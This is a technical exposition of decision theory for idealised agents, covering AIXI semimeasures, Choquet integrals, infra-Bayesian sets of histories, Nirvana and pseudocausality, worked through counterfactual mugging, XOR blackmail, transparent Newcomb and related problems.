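The two interpretations give the same value exactly when ending is as bad as the worst observation that could have followed. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. For example, an agent offered a sure 0.8 instead of pressing would accept it under the death interpretation with d = 0, but would press under the ignorance interpretation with maximin.

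If d is between 0.4 and 1, some single completion gives pressing the same value. For d = 0.7, that completion splits the missing probability equally between green and red. If d is below 0.4, pressing is worth less than under any completion.

### The Choquet integral

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the worst-case value with a Choquet integral. For a utility function f that is never negative, this is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity,

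where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that is certain to go to outcomes worth at least b, wherever the missing probability ends up. In the example, every colour is worth at least 0.4, so ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 0.4. Only green is worth more than that, so ν(f ≥ b) is 0.7 for b between 0.4 and 1. The integral is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. For an ordinary probability distribution, the same formula gives the expected utility.

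For finitely many outcomes, we can also calculate the integral by assigning probability to sets of outcomes. *The Choquet integral as an approximation to density matrices with incomplete information* (2020) gives the rule of multiplying each set's probability by the lowest utility in that set and adding the results. Here, green alone has probability 0.7, red alone has 0.2, and the set {green, red} has 0.1. Green has utility 1 and red has utility 0.4, so the value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.82. By a theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler, the integral of such a semimeasure equals the lower expectation over its core when utilities are bounded.

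### When the standard value function is a worst case

Researchers who study AIXI usually give it a reward rₜ in each round t, with a discount weight γₜ. The standard "recursive" value of a policy π is

V = Σₜ Σ γₜ × rₜ × ν^π(h),

where the inner sum runs over histories h of t rounds, rₜ is the reward at the end of h, and ν^π(h) is the probability of h when the agent follows π. If a history ends, the agent keeps the rewards it has already received and gets nothing more.

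An older "iterative" formula counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example where one action yields a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another yields a tiny reward and the environment continues forever without further rewards. An agent that uses the iterative formula chooses the tiny reward.

Wyeth and Hutter show that the recursive value equals the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards if there are finitely many possible rewards, all nonnegative and one of them 0. In that case, the worst completion gives a reward of 0 in every later round, so the agent ends up with only the rewards it has already received, as it would if it died.

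The "perilous" environment shows why 0 has to be a possible reward. In this environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 ends the history with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2.

| Policy | Recursive value | Worst completion |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

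In the last column, every completion gives a reward of at least 1 in each round, so its total value is at least 1. Each round that action 2 survives gives 1 more, which adds ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + … = 1/3 to that minimum. The two interpretations therefore lead to opposite policies. If we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of the worst completion of "always action 2" falls to 2/3 and both interpretations lead to the same policy, even though the described environment never gives a reward of 0.

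Changing the scale of the rewards can also distinguish the two interpretations. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that, under the recursive formula, ending is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are nonnegative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

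The one-step example shows this if we subtract 1 from the values of green, red and the sure payment but leave death at 0. Under the death interpretation, pressing is now worth −0.12 and the sure payment −0.2, so the agent switches to pressing. Under the worst completion, pressing is worth −0.18, exactly 1 less than before, as it would be with any credal set. The sure payment also falls by 1, so the agent still presses. Shifting d by 1 too would keep the choice stable under the death interpretation, but the recursive formula doesn't do this.

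Wyeth and Hutter also connect the two interpretations by showing that the Choquet integral of a nonnegative utility function is an ordinary expected utility over finite and infinite histories, provided that each history that ends has the lowest utility of any infinite history that continues it (or the greatest lower bound, if there is no lowest). The death interpretation allows other utilities for histories that end, so in general its values aren't Choquet integrals of this kind.

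The continuations here include actions that the agent's policy would never take. This makes no difference when utility depends only on rewards, because any reward on the list can follow any action. But if utility depends directly on actions, the worst continuation may be one in which the agent acts against its own policy.

### What can be computed

AIXI's belief is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate its probabilities with estimates that never decrease. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value of a policy is also lower semicomputable if the semimeasure ν^π and the utility function are lower semicomputable and the utility function is also nonnegative and continuous. The same holds for the value of the best policy if the environment's semimeasure is lower semicomputable. They only sketch the proofs.

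We can see why by stopping the calculation early. Suppose the programs that have printed something so far give green 0.5 and red 0.1, and the final probabilities will be 0.7 and 0.2:

| Utility of the missing part | Early value | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, the worst completion | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

When another program prints a colour, the program's weight moves from the missing part to that colour. This can't lower the value if the missing part already has the worst utility, but otherwise it can, so a value computed early may be too high. The recursive formula has this problem when rewards are negative, because it gives death a value of 0, which is then better than what might have followed. The formula's value is then not lower semicomputable in general.

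The practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter had already shown that a version of AIXI can come within any chosen margin of the best recursive value and still be limit computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses at the agent's actions eventually settle on the right ones. Wyeth and Hutter say their result doesn't directly improve on this. Their result can help show that AIXItl, a version with limited running time and program length, converges to AIXI.

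Requiring utility to be continuous, so that the distant future matters little, ensures that an optimal policy exists. Suppose instead that the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the round in which it first presses a button. Pressing one round later always gives a larger reward, but never pressing gives none, so no policy is optimal.

### Which interpretation fits the universal prior?

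Martin and colleagues support the death interpretation by pointing out that an agent whose policy maps histories to actions can't act if the next observation never arrives. They also show that a semimeasure can represent any sequence of death probabilities.

*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of the research behind Wyeth and Hutter's paper, objects that the link between silent programs and death is weak. The universal prior tends to stop predicting after histories with short descriptions, many of which have nothing to do with damage to the agent. It can also predict the agent's destruction without stopping, for example as a screen that stays blank from then on. A silent program may therefore be better understood as a model that has broken down.

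This view also makes it easier to accept how the loss changes with experience. Suppose one environment ends with probability 0.1 in every round, and a safe one predicts the same colours with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Every observation multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. If they start out equally likely, the risky one has a probability of only about 0.11 after 20 rounds, even if it is the true one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death tends to zero along the history it experiences, if the true environment is computable. If the loss represents death, the agent is falsely reassured by having survived, whereas if it represents silence, the agent is just giving more weight to models that keep making predictions.

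However, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, ignorance about the next observation doesn't by itself justify maximin. The informal account suggests a possible reason for pessimism, since a short program can reproduce a simple history and then continue it in the worst way. But if the best continuation is equally easy to compute, another short program can produce it. This points towards a rule that weighs both the best and worst cases. With equal weights, the button in the example is worth 0.85.

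Another option, Solomonoff normalisation, is to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. Green then has probability 7/9 and red 2/9, and pressing is worth about 0.87. According to the informal account, in a partly adversarial sequence the normalised prior can learn to predict some bits that the original prior fails to learn. But as Hutter notes, the normalised prior is no longer lower semicomputable. Normalising also chooses one completion, by assuming that the silent programs would have made the same predictions on average as the others.

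### Ellsberg's urn as an unfinished prediction

A single semimeasure can represent the credal set for Ellsberg's three-coloured urn. Suppose you first learn whether the ball is red, then its exact colour. The semimeasure gives "red" probability 1/3 and "not red" 2/3, and makes no further prediction after "not red". Its completions are exactly Ellsberg's credal set, in which black has a probability between 0 and 2/3.

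If we treat the unfinished history "not red" as an outcome, we have one precise distribution, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. For each bet, we can find the utility of "not red" that gives the maximin value:

| Bet on | Lower expectation | Utility of "not red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1 |

A single distribution now reproduces Ellsberg's pattern, which no distribution over the three colours alone can do, but only if the utility of the unfinished history depends on the bet. If that utility were the same number d for every bet, "red or yellow" would be worth 1/3 more than "black or yellow", whereas most people prefer "black or yellow".

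The translation also depends on the order of the observations. Suppose you first learn whether the ball is yellow. The lowest probabilities in the credal set are 0 for "yellow" and 1/3 for "not yellow", so a semimeasure with these values is missing 2/3 from the start. Its completions can assign all of it to red, so the lower expectation of "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0. This happens because a semimeasure can attach missing probability only to the set of all continuations of some history, and {black, yellow} is no longer such a set.

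Dempster and Shafer's belief functions avoid this restriction by allowing probability on any set of outcomes. *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021) explains that each of these functions also has a core, and that the function gives the lowest probability each event has under any distribution in the core. Belief functions still can't represent some credal sets, such as the set of all distributions over three colours in which no colour has a probability above 1/2. In this set, the lowest probability is 0 for any single colour and 1/2 for any two colours together. To match these numbers, a belief function would have to put 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 3/2, but the total must be 1.

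## A set of probabilities over whole histories

A set of distributions over full histories, like a single distribution, does not take the policy as an input. With a single distribution, we handled this by conditioning on one action at a time. A set allows another method, which can recommend choices that no set of environments would.

### Ruling out histories

Let D be a set of distributions over full histories, and let utilities run from 0 to 1. We evaluate a policy π as follows:

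1. For each member μ of D, separate the histories that π could produce from those that contain an action π would not take.
2. Keep the utilities of the first group and give every history in the second group a utility of 1.
3. Calculate the expected utility under each member and take the lowest.

In symbols, with h ~ π for "π could produce h",

V(π) = min over μ in D of [ Σ μ(h) × U(h) over all h ~ π, plus μ(all other histories) ].

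The agent then picks the policy with the highest V. Infra-Bayesian writers also call this rule disambiguative decision theory, because choosing a policy removes the ambiguity about what the agent does.

Histories in which the agent departs from π get the highest utility, 1, because they contradict the assumption that the agent follows π. An agent that looks for the worst thing that could happen should never find it in a contradiction. Mathematics uses the same convention for the minimum of an empty list. Removing items from a list can never lower its minimum, so when no items are left, the minimum is defined as the highest value available, which is 1 here and infinity if utilities have no upper limit.

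The rule looks more natural if we use losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities. An excluded history then adds no loss, so we can delete it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* takes this approach, using distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than one, and interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

This is the update for affine measures with an outside utility of 1. Updating on an observation would require the agent's actual utility instead of 1, but this update doesn't, because the agent has no reason to care about histories that its own policy rules out.

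Any belief about environments can be translated into a belief about histories without changing the value of any policy. For a single environment, let D be the set of distributions over histories that the policies produce in it. Suppose π′ is evaluated against the distribution produced by another policy π. The two policies give the same probability to every history that both could produce, and the remaining probability counts as 1. The result is therefore at least as high as the value of π′ in the environment, and the distribution that π′ itself produces gives the minimum. The same argument works for a set of environments. The reverse translation, from histories to environments, can fail.

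### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks you for a small payment, which you can make or refuse. After heads, it gives you a large reward, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Suppose that you know its predictions are always right, and that the utilities are:

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Heads, rewarded | 0.45 |
| Heads, not rewarded | 0.25 |
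| Tails, pay | 0.20 |
| Tails, refuse | 0.25 |

We can describe the problem by a set containing two probability distributions and their mixtures. The "payer" distribution gives probability 1/2 each to the histories "heads, rewarded" and "tails, pay". The "refuser" distribution gives probability 1/2 each to "heads, not rewarded" and "tails, refuse".

If you pay, the only history you rule out is "tails, refuse". If you refuse, you rule out "tails, pay". Both heads histories stay, because you make no choice in them. The values are:

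| Your policy | Under the payer member | Under the refuser member | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.325 | ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 1 = 0.625 | 0.325 |
| Refuse | ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 1 = 0.725 | ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Paying guarantees 0.325 and refusing guarantees 0.25, so you pay. You still pay after seeing tails if your update keeps the utility from heads in b, because this preserves the ranking of the two policies.

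Counting excluded histories as 1 matters here. If they counted as 0, paying would be worth 0.125, its value under the refuser member, and refusing would be worth 0.225, its value under the payer member. You would refuse, and each policy's value would come from a member that describes someone who does the opposite.

### Why no set of environments agrees

Now suppose that your belief is an environment with a fair coin, in which the reward follows heads with probability r. The history up to that point doesn't include what you would have done after tails, so r is the same whether you are a payer or a refuser. Your two policies are worth:

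- Pay: ½ × [0.45r + 0.25(1 − r)] + ½ × 0.20
- Refuse: ½ × [0.45r + 0.25(1 − r)] + ½ × 0.25

Refusing is better by 0.025, whatever r is. For a set of such environments, the lowest value of refusing is therefore 0.025 higher than the lowest value of paying. Averaging over a prior preserves this difference, so no ordinary Bayesian with a prior over these environments prefers to pay.

Refusing is at least as good in other environments. If the coin is biased, refusing is better by 0.05 times the probability of tails. Attaching a guaranteed amount of utility to each environment doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to both policies.

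According to *Formalizing Newcombian problems*, causal decision theory, which treats an action as an intervention, and evidential decision theory, which conditions on the action, both recommend refusing as well. They are arguably right, since by the time the predictor asks for the payment, you can no longer get the reward. But if you could make a binding promise before the toss, and the predictor could see it, you would promise to pay, because 0.325 is more than 0.25. With the set over histories, you choose to pay even without a promise.

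The set is as important as the rule. Suppose we replace the set with a single mixture that gives weight w to the payer member and 1 − w to the refuser member. Paying is then worth 0.325w + 0.625(1 − w) and refusing is worth 0.725w + 0.25(1 − w), so paying is better only if w is below about 0.48. Unless w is close to one half, an agent with this belief pays if it expects to refuse and refuses if it expects to pay.

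### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader objects that the method seems equivalent to evidential decision theory with zero probability on wrong predictions. The reply is that the two approaches agree on Newcomb's problem, where both take only the opaque box, but differ on counterfactual mugging. In that problem, an agent that sees tails and conditions on it no longer gives any weight to the reward after heads.

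The two approaches also differ in the opposite direction, in a problem called XOR blackmail. There is a 1% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether it does and can predict you. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- You have no termites and you will pay.
- You have termites and you will not pay.

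Evidential decision theory recommends paying when the letter arrives, because paying is then evidence that you have no termites. But paying only changes who gets letters, not who has termites. People who pay get a letter when they have no termites, and people who refuse get one when they do.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems* scores the outcomes by loss: 0 for no cost, 0.001 for the payment and 1 for termites. Again the set has one member for each policy. The payer member has a 0.99 chance of "letter, pay" and a 0.01 chance of "no letter, termites". The refuser member has a 0.99 chance of "no letter, no termites" and a 0.01 chance of "letter, refuse, termites". After we delete the excluded histories, the losses are:

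| Your policy | Under the payer member | Under the refuser member | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

You refuse, as causal decision theory also recommends. So the rule recommends the opposite of evidential decision theory in both problems, paying in one and refusing in the other. In each, it picks the policy that would be best if the predictor could see your policy.

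### Pseudocausality

In both problems, each policy got its lowest value from the member that predicted it correctly. This was not guaranteed, because the set contains both members whatever you do and so doesn't require predictions to be correct. The member that predicted wrongly gave a higher value only because it put some probability on a contradiction, which counts as 1.

Suppose the coin in the mugging lands tails with probability only 0.1. If you pay and the predictor expects you to, you get 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.425. If you pay and it expects you to refuse, you lose the reward after heads and the contradiction appears only after tails, so you get 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325. The worst case for a payer is now a wrong prediction, so under the set, paying is worth 0.325 rather than the 0.425 it is worth with a reliable predictor. You still pay, because refusing is worth only 0.25.

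We can state in general when this problem does not arise. Let Θ be a belief function, so that Θ(π) describes what happens when the world correctly expects π. Write W(π′, π) for the value of following π′ when the world expects π. To calculate it, we take the members of Θ(π), count every history that π′ could not produce as 1, and find the lowest expected utility. Θ is pseudocausal if

W(π′, π) ≥ W(π′, π′)

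for every pair of policies π and π′ and every utility function between 0 and 1. In Appel's interpretation, reality has no incentive to mispredict the agent. If the world gets you wrong, you do at least as well as if it had got you right, because your chance of exposing the mistake outweighs any harm the mistake does.

The condition must hold for every utility function, not just the one in the table. For example, one belief function returns only the payer distribution if you pay and only the refuser distribution if you refuse. With a fair coin and the utilities in the table, it meets the condition. But if you valued "heads, rewarded" and "tails, pay" at 1 and "heads, not rewarded" at 0, paying would be worth 1 with a correct prediction and only 0.5 with a wrong one, so this belief function isn't pseudocausal.

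The condition is weaker if utilities have no upper limit and a contradiction counts as infinite utility. A wrong prediction can then hurt you only if you have no chance of exposing it. In this case, pseudocausality roughly means that what happens to you can't depend on what your policy would do in situations of probability zero. The belief function with one distribution for each policy satisfies this weaker condition, because someone who pays but was predicted to refuse exposes the mistake half the time.

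### From histories to a belief function and back

Every set D of distributions over histories produces a pseudocausal belief function. To get Θ(π) from D, we assign utility 1 to the histories that π could not produce. To find W(π′, π), we also assign utility 1 to the histories that π′ could not produce. If we evaluate π′ against D directly, we make only the second change. Since no utility is above 1, W(π′, π) can't be lower than the value we get by evaluating π′ directly.

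The converse also holds. Start with a pseudocausal Θ and collect the members of Θ(π) for every policy π into one set. If we evaluate π′ against this set, we get the lowest value of W(π′, π) over all π. By the pseudocausality condition, that lowest value is W(π′, π′), so we recover Θ(π′) exactly. (The members may be affine measures instead of ordinary distributions, since counting a history as 1 moves its probability into b.)

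Theorem 3 in Appel's article, the pseudocausal commutative square theorem, extends this correspondence to two step-by-step forms of the belief. In one, a full history is fixed at the start and serves as the state of the world. If the agent's action matches the next action in that history, the next observation appears and the rest of the history becomes the new state. Otherwise, the step ends in a contradiction with value 1. If we start from a pseudocausal belief function, translating between the four forms gives the same result by any route.

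If we start from a set D over histories, the theorem requires that converting D into a belief function and then collecting the results gives back the same lower expectations. A credal set with finitely many corners meets this condition exactly when, for each corner, a single deterministic policy could produce every history to which the corner gives positive probability. The two members in the mugging have this property. Their even mixture on its own does not, because it gives positive probability to both "tails, pay" and "tails, refuse", and no deterministic policy could produce both.

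Theorem 4 starts from a step-by-step model with any hidden states, not just full histories. The model has a starting belief about the state, and for each state and action it gives a generalised set of probabilities for the next state and observation. This set may contain affine measures, or be a contradiction. The theorem requires these transitions to be regular, which mainly means three things:

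- The value of a continuation can't jump upwards in the limit as one state approaches another.
- A change of size d in the payoffs changes the value by at most d.
- A guaranteed payoff of c is worth at least c.

If the transitions are regular, running the model forward from its starting belief produces a pseudocausal belief function, though we may have to rescale its values to run from 0 to 1. If every transition is also an ordinary credal set, the belief function is causal as well. We therefore need more general transitions for such a model to link heads and tails in the mugging, such as one that ends in a contradiction when the agent refuses in a state where it is predicted to pay.

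Theorem 4 applies to models in which the policy affects events only through the agent's actions. A model whose starting state also depends on the whole policy can produce acausal beliefs, in which a wrong prediction may never be detected.

### The cosmic ray problem

Counting contradictions as 1 has an awkward consequence for a belief that predicts the agent's own action. Appel illustrates this with the cosmic ray problem. An agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.5. A cosmic ray may hit the agent's circuits and flip its action. The damage also ruins the agent's later decisions, so any history with a ray is worth 0.

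Suppose the agent is nearly sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a ray made it do so. If it conditions on each action, going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0. So it goes left, which confirms its prediction, although going right without a ray would have been better.

We can describe the problem as a belief over histories in several ways. Appel considers three:

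- **One distribution.** The agent goes left without a ray with probability 0.999, and a ray sends it right with probability 0.001.
- **Two certain outcomes.** One member is certain that the agent goes left without a ray. The other is certain that it goes right because of a ray.
- **Two intentions.** In one member, the agent means to go left, and a ray sends it right with probability 0.001. In the other, it means to go right, and a ray sends it left with probability 0.001.

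The values are:

| Belief | Go left | Go right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution | 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 | Right |
| Two certain outcomes | min(0.4, 1) = 0.4 | min(1, 0) = 0 | Left |
| Two intentions | min(0.4006, 0.999) = 0.4006 | min(0.999, 0.5005) = 0.5005 | Right |

In the first row, the agent goes right for a bad reason. The 0.999 is the probability that the belief gave to going left, which counts as a contradiction once the agent goes right. The value doesn't depend on what the agent would find there, so it would be the same even if going right meant launching nuclear weapons.

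To see how general this is, suppose a member gives an action probability p and the action has expected utility u under that member when the agent takes it. Its value is then

p × u + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p × (1 − u).

With a single distribution, the agent picks the action with the smallest p × (1 − u). An action with p = 0.001 is worth at least 0.999, however bad its consequences are. Infra-Bayesian writers call this behaviour diagonalisation because the agent acts to make its own prediction wrong.

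The solution is to include, for each action, a member under which the agent is likely to take it. In the second row, one member gives going right probability 1 and utility 0, and this sets the minimum. The member that gives going right probability 0 assigns it a value of 1, so it doesn't affect the minimum. One member that makes an action likely is enough to remove the incentive to act unpredictably, and the agent then evaluates each action's consequences using the members that make that action likely.

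A member that gives an action a lower probability than others do can still determine the action's value if it also assigns a low enough utility. In Appel's example, one member gives a policy probability 1 and utility 0.8, and another gives it probability 0.3 and utility 0.1. The second member's value is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, so it determines the minimum.

A single distribution does even worse if contradicting the belief counts as infinitely good. Both actions in the first row then have infinite expected value, because each has some chance of contradicting the belief, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

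Appel also offers a reason why an agent should be so uncertain about its own actions. Its decision process can look at what its beliefs predict, compute further, and then choose a different action. The agent is therefore like an opponent with more computing power than the process that forms its beliefs, and a set of probabilities is better suited to such opponents than a precise forecast.

### Who chooses the set?

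The obvious objection is that the agent's choice now depends on how someone writes the problem down. The story about cosmic rays is the same each time, but the agent goes right with the first belief, left with the second and right with the third. If we can get either choice by picking a suitable set, it is unclear what the rule contributes.

Appel responds that the last two sets describe different situations, and that each answer is right for its own situation. In the set with two certain outcomes, choosing to go right causes a ray, so the agent should go left. In the set with two intentions, rays are equally rare whichever way the agent intends to go, so it should go right. The first set describes neither situation properly, because it does not describe an agent that decides to go right.

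This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but the causal assumptions that a single distribution over histories leaves out now have to enter through the choice of the set's members. Whoever chooses the members has to decide what would happen if the agent did something it has never done, and the rule uses that answer as an input.

The result also depends on what counts as an action. In the "two intentions" belief, the actions in the histories are what the agent physically does, so a policy of going left rules out the history in which a ray sends it right. The ray therefore counts in favour of going left. The actual value of deciding to go left is 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.3996, but the rule adds 0.001 to this. The error doesn't affect the comparison here, because the rule also adds 0.001 to the value of going right.

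But suppose rays flip 30% of decisions to go left and still 0.1% of decisions to go right. According to the rule, going left is now worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.5005 for going right. The agent goes left, although deciding to go left is really worth 0.28. We can fix this by recording the agent's decision as its action and the effect of the ray as an observation. Left is then worth 0.28 and right 0.4995, so the agent goes right.

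With a single distribution, adding a constant to the actions' utilities can also change the agent's choice if a contradiction keeps utility 1. Suppose actions A and B have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and utilities 0.2 and 0.4. A is worth 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68 and B is worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so the agent picks A. If we add 0.4 to both utilities, A is worth 0.84 and B is worth 0.88, so it picks B. With a credal set for each policy, adding a constant to every utility never changes the choice.

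An agent that doesn't know which set is right can put a prior over the sets and value each policy at the weighted average of its values under them. Suppose the agent gives the "two intentions" belief weight w and the "two certain outcomes" belief weight 1 − w. Going right is worth 0.5005w, and going left is worth 0.4006w + 0.4(1 − w), so the agent goes right only if w is above about 0.8. One safe trip to the right would refute the belief that going right always comes with a ray, but if w is lower, the agent never makes that trip.

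## Adding an outcome of maximal utility

In counterfactual mugging, some set of distributions over histories makes paying the best choice, but no set of environments does. We can remove this difference by adding an imaginary observation, which infra-Bayesian writers call Nirvana. The agent sees Nirvana as soon as its actions depart from the history that a member of its belief predicts, and it sees only Nirvana from then on. Any history that contains Nirvana has the maximum utility, 1.

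### Environments that defend a history

Take the history "A, green, B, red" on the machine with two buttons. A deterministic environment defends this history if it shows the history's lights for as long as the agent presses the history's buttons, and shows Nirvana after any other press. The definition also lets Nirvana appear early, so three environments defend this history:

| First press A | First press B | Then A, after "A, green" | Then B, after "A, green" |
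|---|---|---|---|
| green | Nirvana | Nirvana | red |
| green | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana |
| Nirvana | Nirvana | – | – |

Only the first row matters to an agent that looks for the worst case, because Nirvana is worth at least as much as anything it replaces.

Suppose a policy π interacts with the first-row environment for a history h. If π could produce h, then h happens and the agent gets U(h). If not, the agent reaches Nirvana and gets 1. The rule for sets of histories gives the same utilities, since it assigns 1 to every history that π could not produce. So if we replace each history with the environments that defend it, a set of distributions over histories becomes a set of priors over deterministic environments, and every policy keeps its value.

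Theorem 7 in Appel's article states that adding Nirvana to the observations turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, which therefore passes the intersection test for beliefs that come from environments. Every policy keeps its value if the utility function gives 1 to histories with Nirvana and stays the same elsewhere. The theorem also shows that we get the same result if we instead change the step-by-step model so that a wrong action leads to a permanent Nirvana state rather than a contradiction. If the original belief was a credal set, the new model is a crisp supra-POMDP.

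Here are the environments for counterfactual mugging, with the utilities from the previous section:

| History | Value of paying in the environment that defends it | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, rewarded | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Heads, not rewarded | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails, pay | 0.20 | 1 |
| Tails, refuse | 1 | 0.25 |

The payer member of the belief averages the first and third rows, and the refuser member averages the other two. The lowest values are unchanged at 0.325 for paying and 0.25 for refusing, so the agent still pays.

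The earlier proof that no set of environments recommends paying relied on the fact that refusing was at least as good as paying in every environment. Paying is better in the last row of the table, which exists only because of the new observation.

### A set of environments, but not a prior

Adding Nirvana moves the value of a contradiction from the belief into the utility function. Without Nirvana, the 1 for an excluded history goes into b, the guaranteed utility of an affine measure. With Nirvana, the belief about the mugging contains only ordinary probability distributions, and the 1 is the utility of one observation. Someone with different values can adopt this belief unchanged, but only if they also value Nirvana above everything else.

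The result is still a set. A Bayesian that averages the two members with suitable weights also pays, but it values paying at 0.48 or more because it assigns a probability of at least 0.26 to reaching Nirvana. If the predictor is always right, the agent never reaches Nirvana. The maximin agent doesn't expect to reach it, because it judges each policy by the worst member, which is the one that predicts that policy correctly.

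The repair also requires the agent's policies to be deterministic. Suppose the agent could pay with probability 0.61 by tossing a private coin that appears in no history. Its expected utility would be about 0.48 under both members, again because it would sometimes contradict each of them. If Nirvana were infinitely good, any randomising would have infinite value. The results of dice and coins therefore have to count as observations.

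### Beliefs that depend on the whole policy

An acausal belief function allows events to depend on the policy in any way. To represent one, we can label each history with the policy it belongs to. When the agent chooses a policy, it rules out all histories with other labels, and these are assigned the maximal utility, 1. Appel shows that every belief function has such a representation, subject to some technical conditions. A wrong prediction of the policy is then contradicted immediately, even if the agent would never have had a chance to expose it.

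An environment's responses can depend only on actions, not on labels, so we have to drop the labels before we can use Nirvana. Theorem 8 in Appel's article shows that dropping them always gives a pseudocausal belief function, which we can turn into a set of environments using Theorem 7. But without the labels, predictions no longer have to be correct. The set for each policy still contains the members that predict it correctly, so no policy gains value, but some may lose a lot.

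Assuming that the predictor is right doesn't avoid the problem, because an agent can't build an accurate predictor into a precise model of the world. Kosoy explains why in an interview with Daniel Filan. If something in the environment can predict the agent, the agent can't also predict that thing, because it could then look up the prediction and do the opposite. The belief therefore has to leave the prediction open, and only Nirvana discourages wrong predictions.

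### Transparent Newcomb

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows how much value can disappear. The agent sees whether each box is full before it chooses. The small box is always full and adds 0.1 to the agent's utility. The large box adds 0.8, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full.

Suppose the predictor never errs. An agent that would take only the large box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty, gets 0.8, while an agent that would always take both gets 0.1. Without labels, however, the belief also contains "large box empty, take both" as a possible history for the first agent. This history is consistent with the agent's policy, so it does not lead to Nirvana, and the policy is worth only 0.1.

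| Predictor | Policy | Value if predicted correctly | Nirvana worth 1 | Nirvana infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Large box only, if full | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Never errs | Always both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Errs 1% of the time | Large box only, if full | 0.793 | 0.109 | 0.793 |
| Errs 1% of the time | Always both | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

(For the predictor that errs, the third column treats its expectation of the policy as correct but includes the 1% of cases where it fills or empties the box by mistake.)

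With a perfect predictor, the two policies tie, so the agent has no reason to choose the better one. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, an agent that it wrongly expects to take both boxes will see the large box full 1% of the time. By taking only that box, the agent proves the prediction wrong and reaches Nirvana. If Nirvana is infinitely good, this is enough for the agent to value the policy correctly. If Nirvana is worth 1, the agent still picks the better policy, but by a margin of only 0.001, and it greatly underestimates what that policy will earn.

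XOR blackmail doesn't have this difficulty, even with a perfect predictor. An agent that refuses to pay makes the letter less likely to arrive. If the blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay, the letter arrives more often, and each time the agent can refuse and expose the mistake. In transparent Newcomb, a wrong prediction leaves the box empty, and the agent could only have proved the prediction wrong when facing a full box. More generally, according to Appel, perfect predictors cause trouble when an agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when it makes a bad situation worse to prevent it.

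Appel and Kosoy proposed two ways to handle perfect predictors. In the first, a coin occasionally reverses the agent's intended action, and the predictor takes the coin into account. If it predicts that the agent will intend to take both boxes, it fills the large box whenever the coin will reverse that choice. The agent then sees a full box and intends to take it alone, which contradicts the prediction. In the second, the agent still has a chance of reaching Nirvana, but an infinitely small one. When Nirvana is infinitely good, even this chance counts as infinitely valuable, so members with wrong predictions are no longer the worst case. This second method lets every acausal hypothesis in their framework take a causal form, although its members are no longer ordinary environments.

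### Judgement by Anubis

A wrong prediction can do harm even if the agent has some chance of exposing it. In Appel's example, an agent dies in Egypt and comes before the god Anubis, who either admits it to the afterlife or has the monster Ammit devour it. Anubis decides according to what the agent would do in an unlikely situation in the afterlife.

Here is a version with numbers. The afterlife is worth 0.8 and being devoured is worth 0. Anubis admits an agent for certain if he expects it to behave well in the situation, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The situation comes up for one in ten of those he admits. If Anubis judges a well-behaved agent correctly, it gets 0.8. If he misjudges it, it gets into the afterlife without facing the situation with probability 0.09, and it exposes his mistake with probability 0.01. This is worth

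0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.082,

so the value of behaving well falls by almost nine tenths when we drop the labels.

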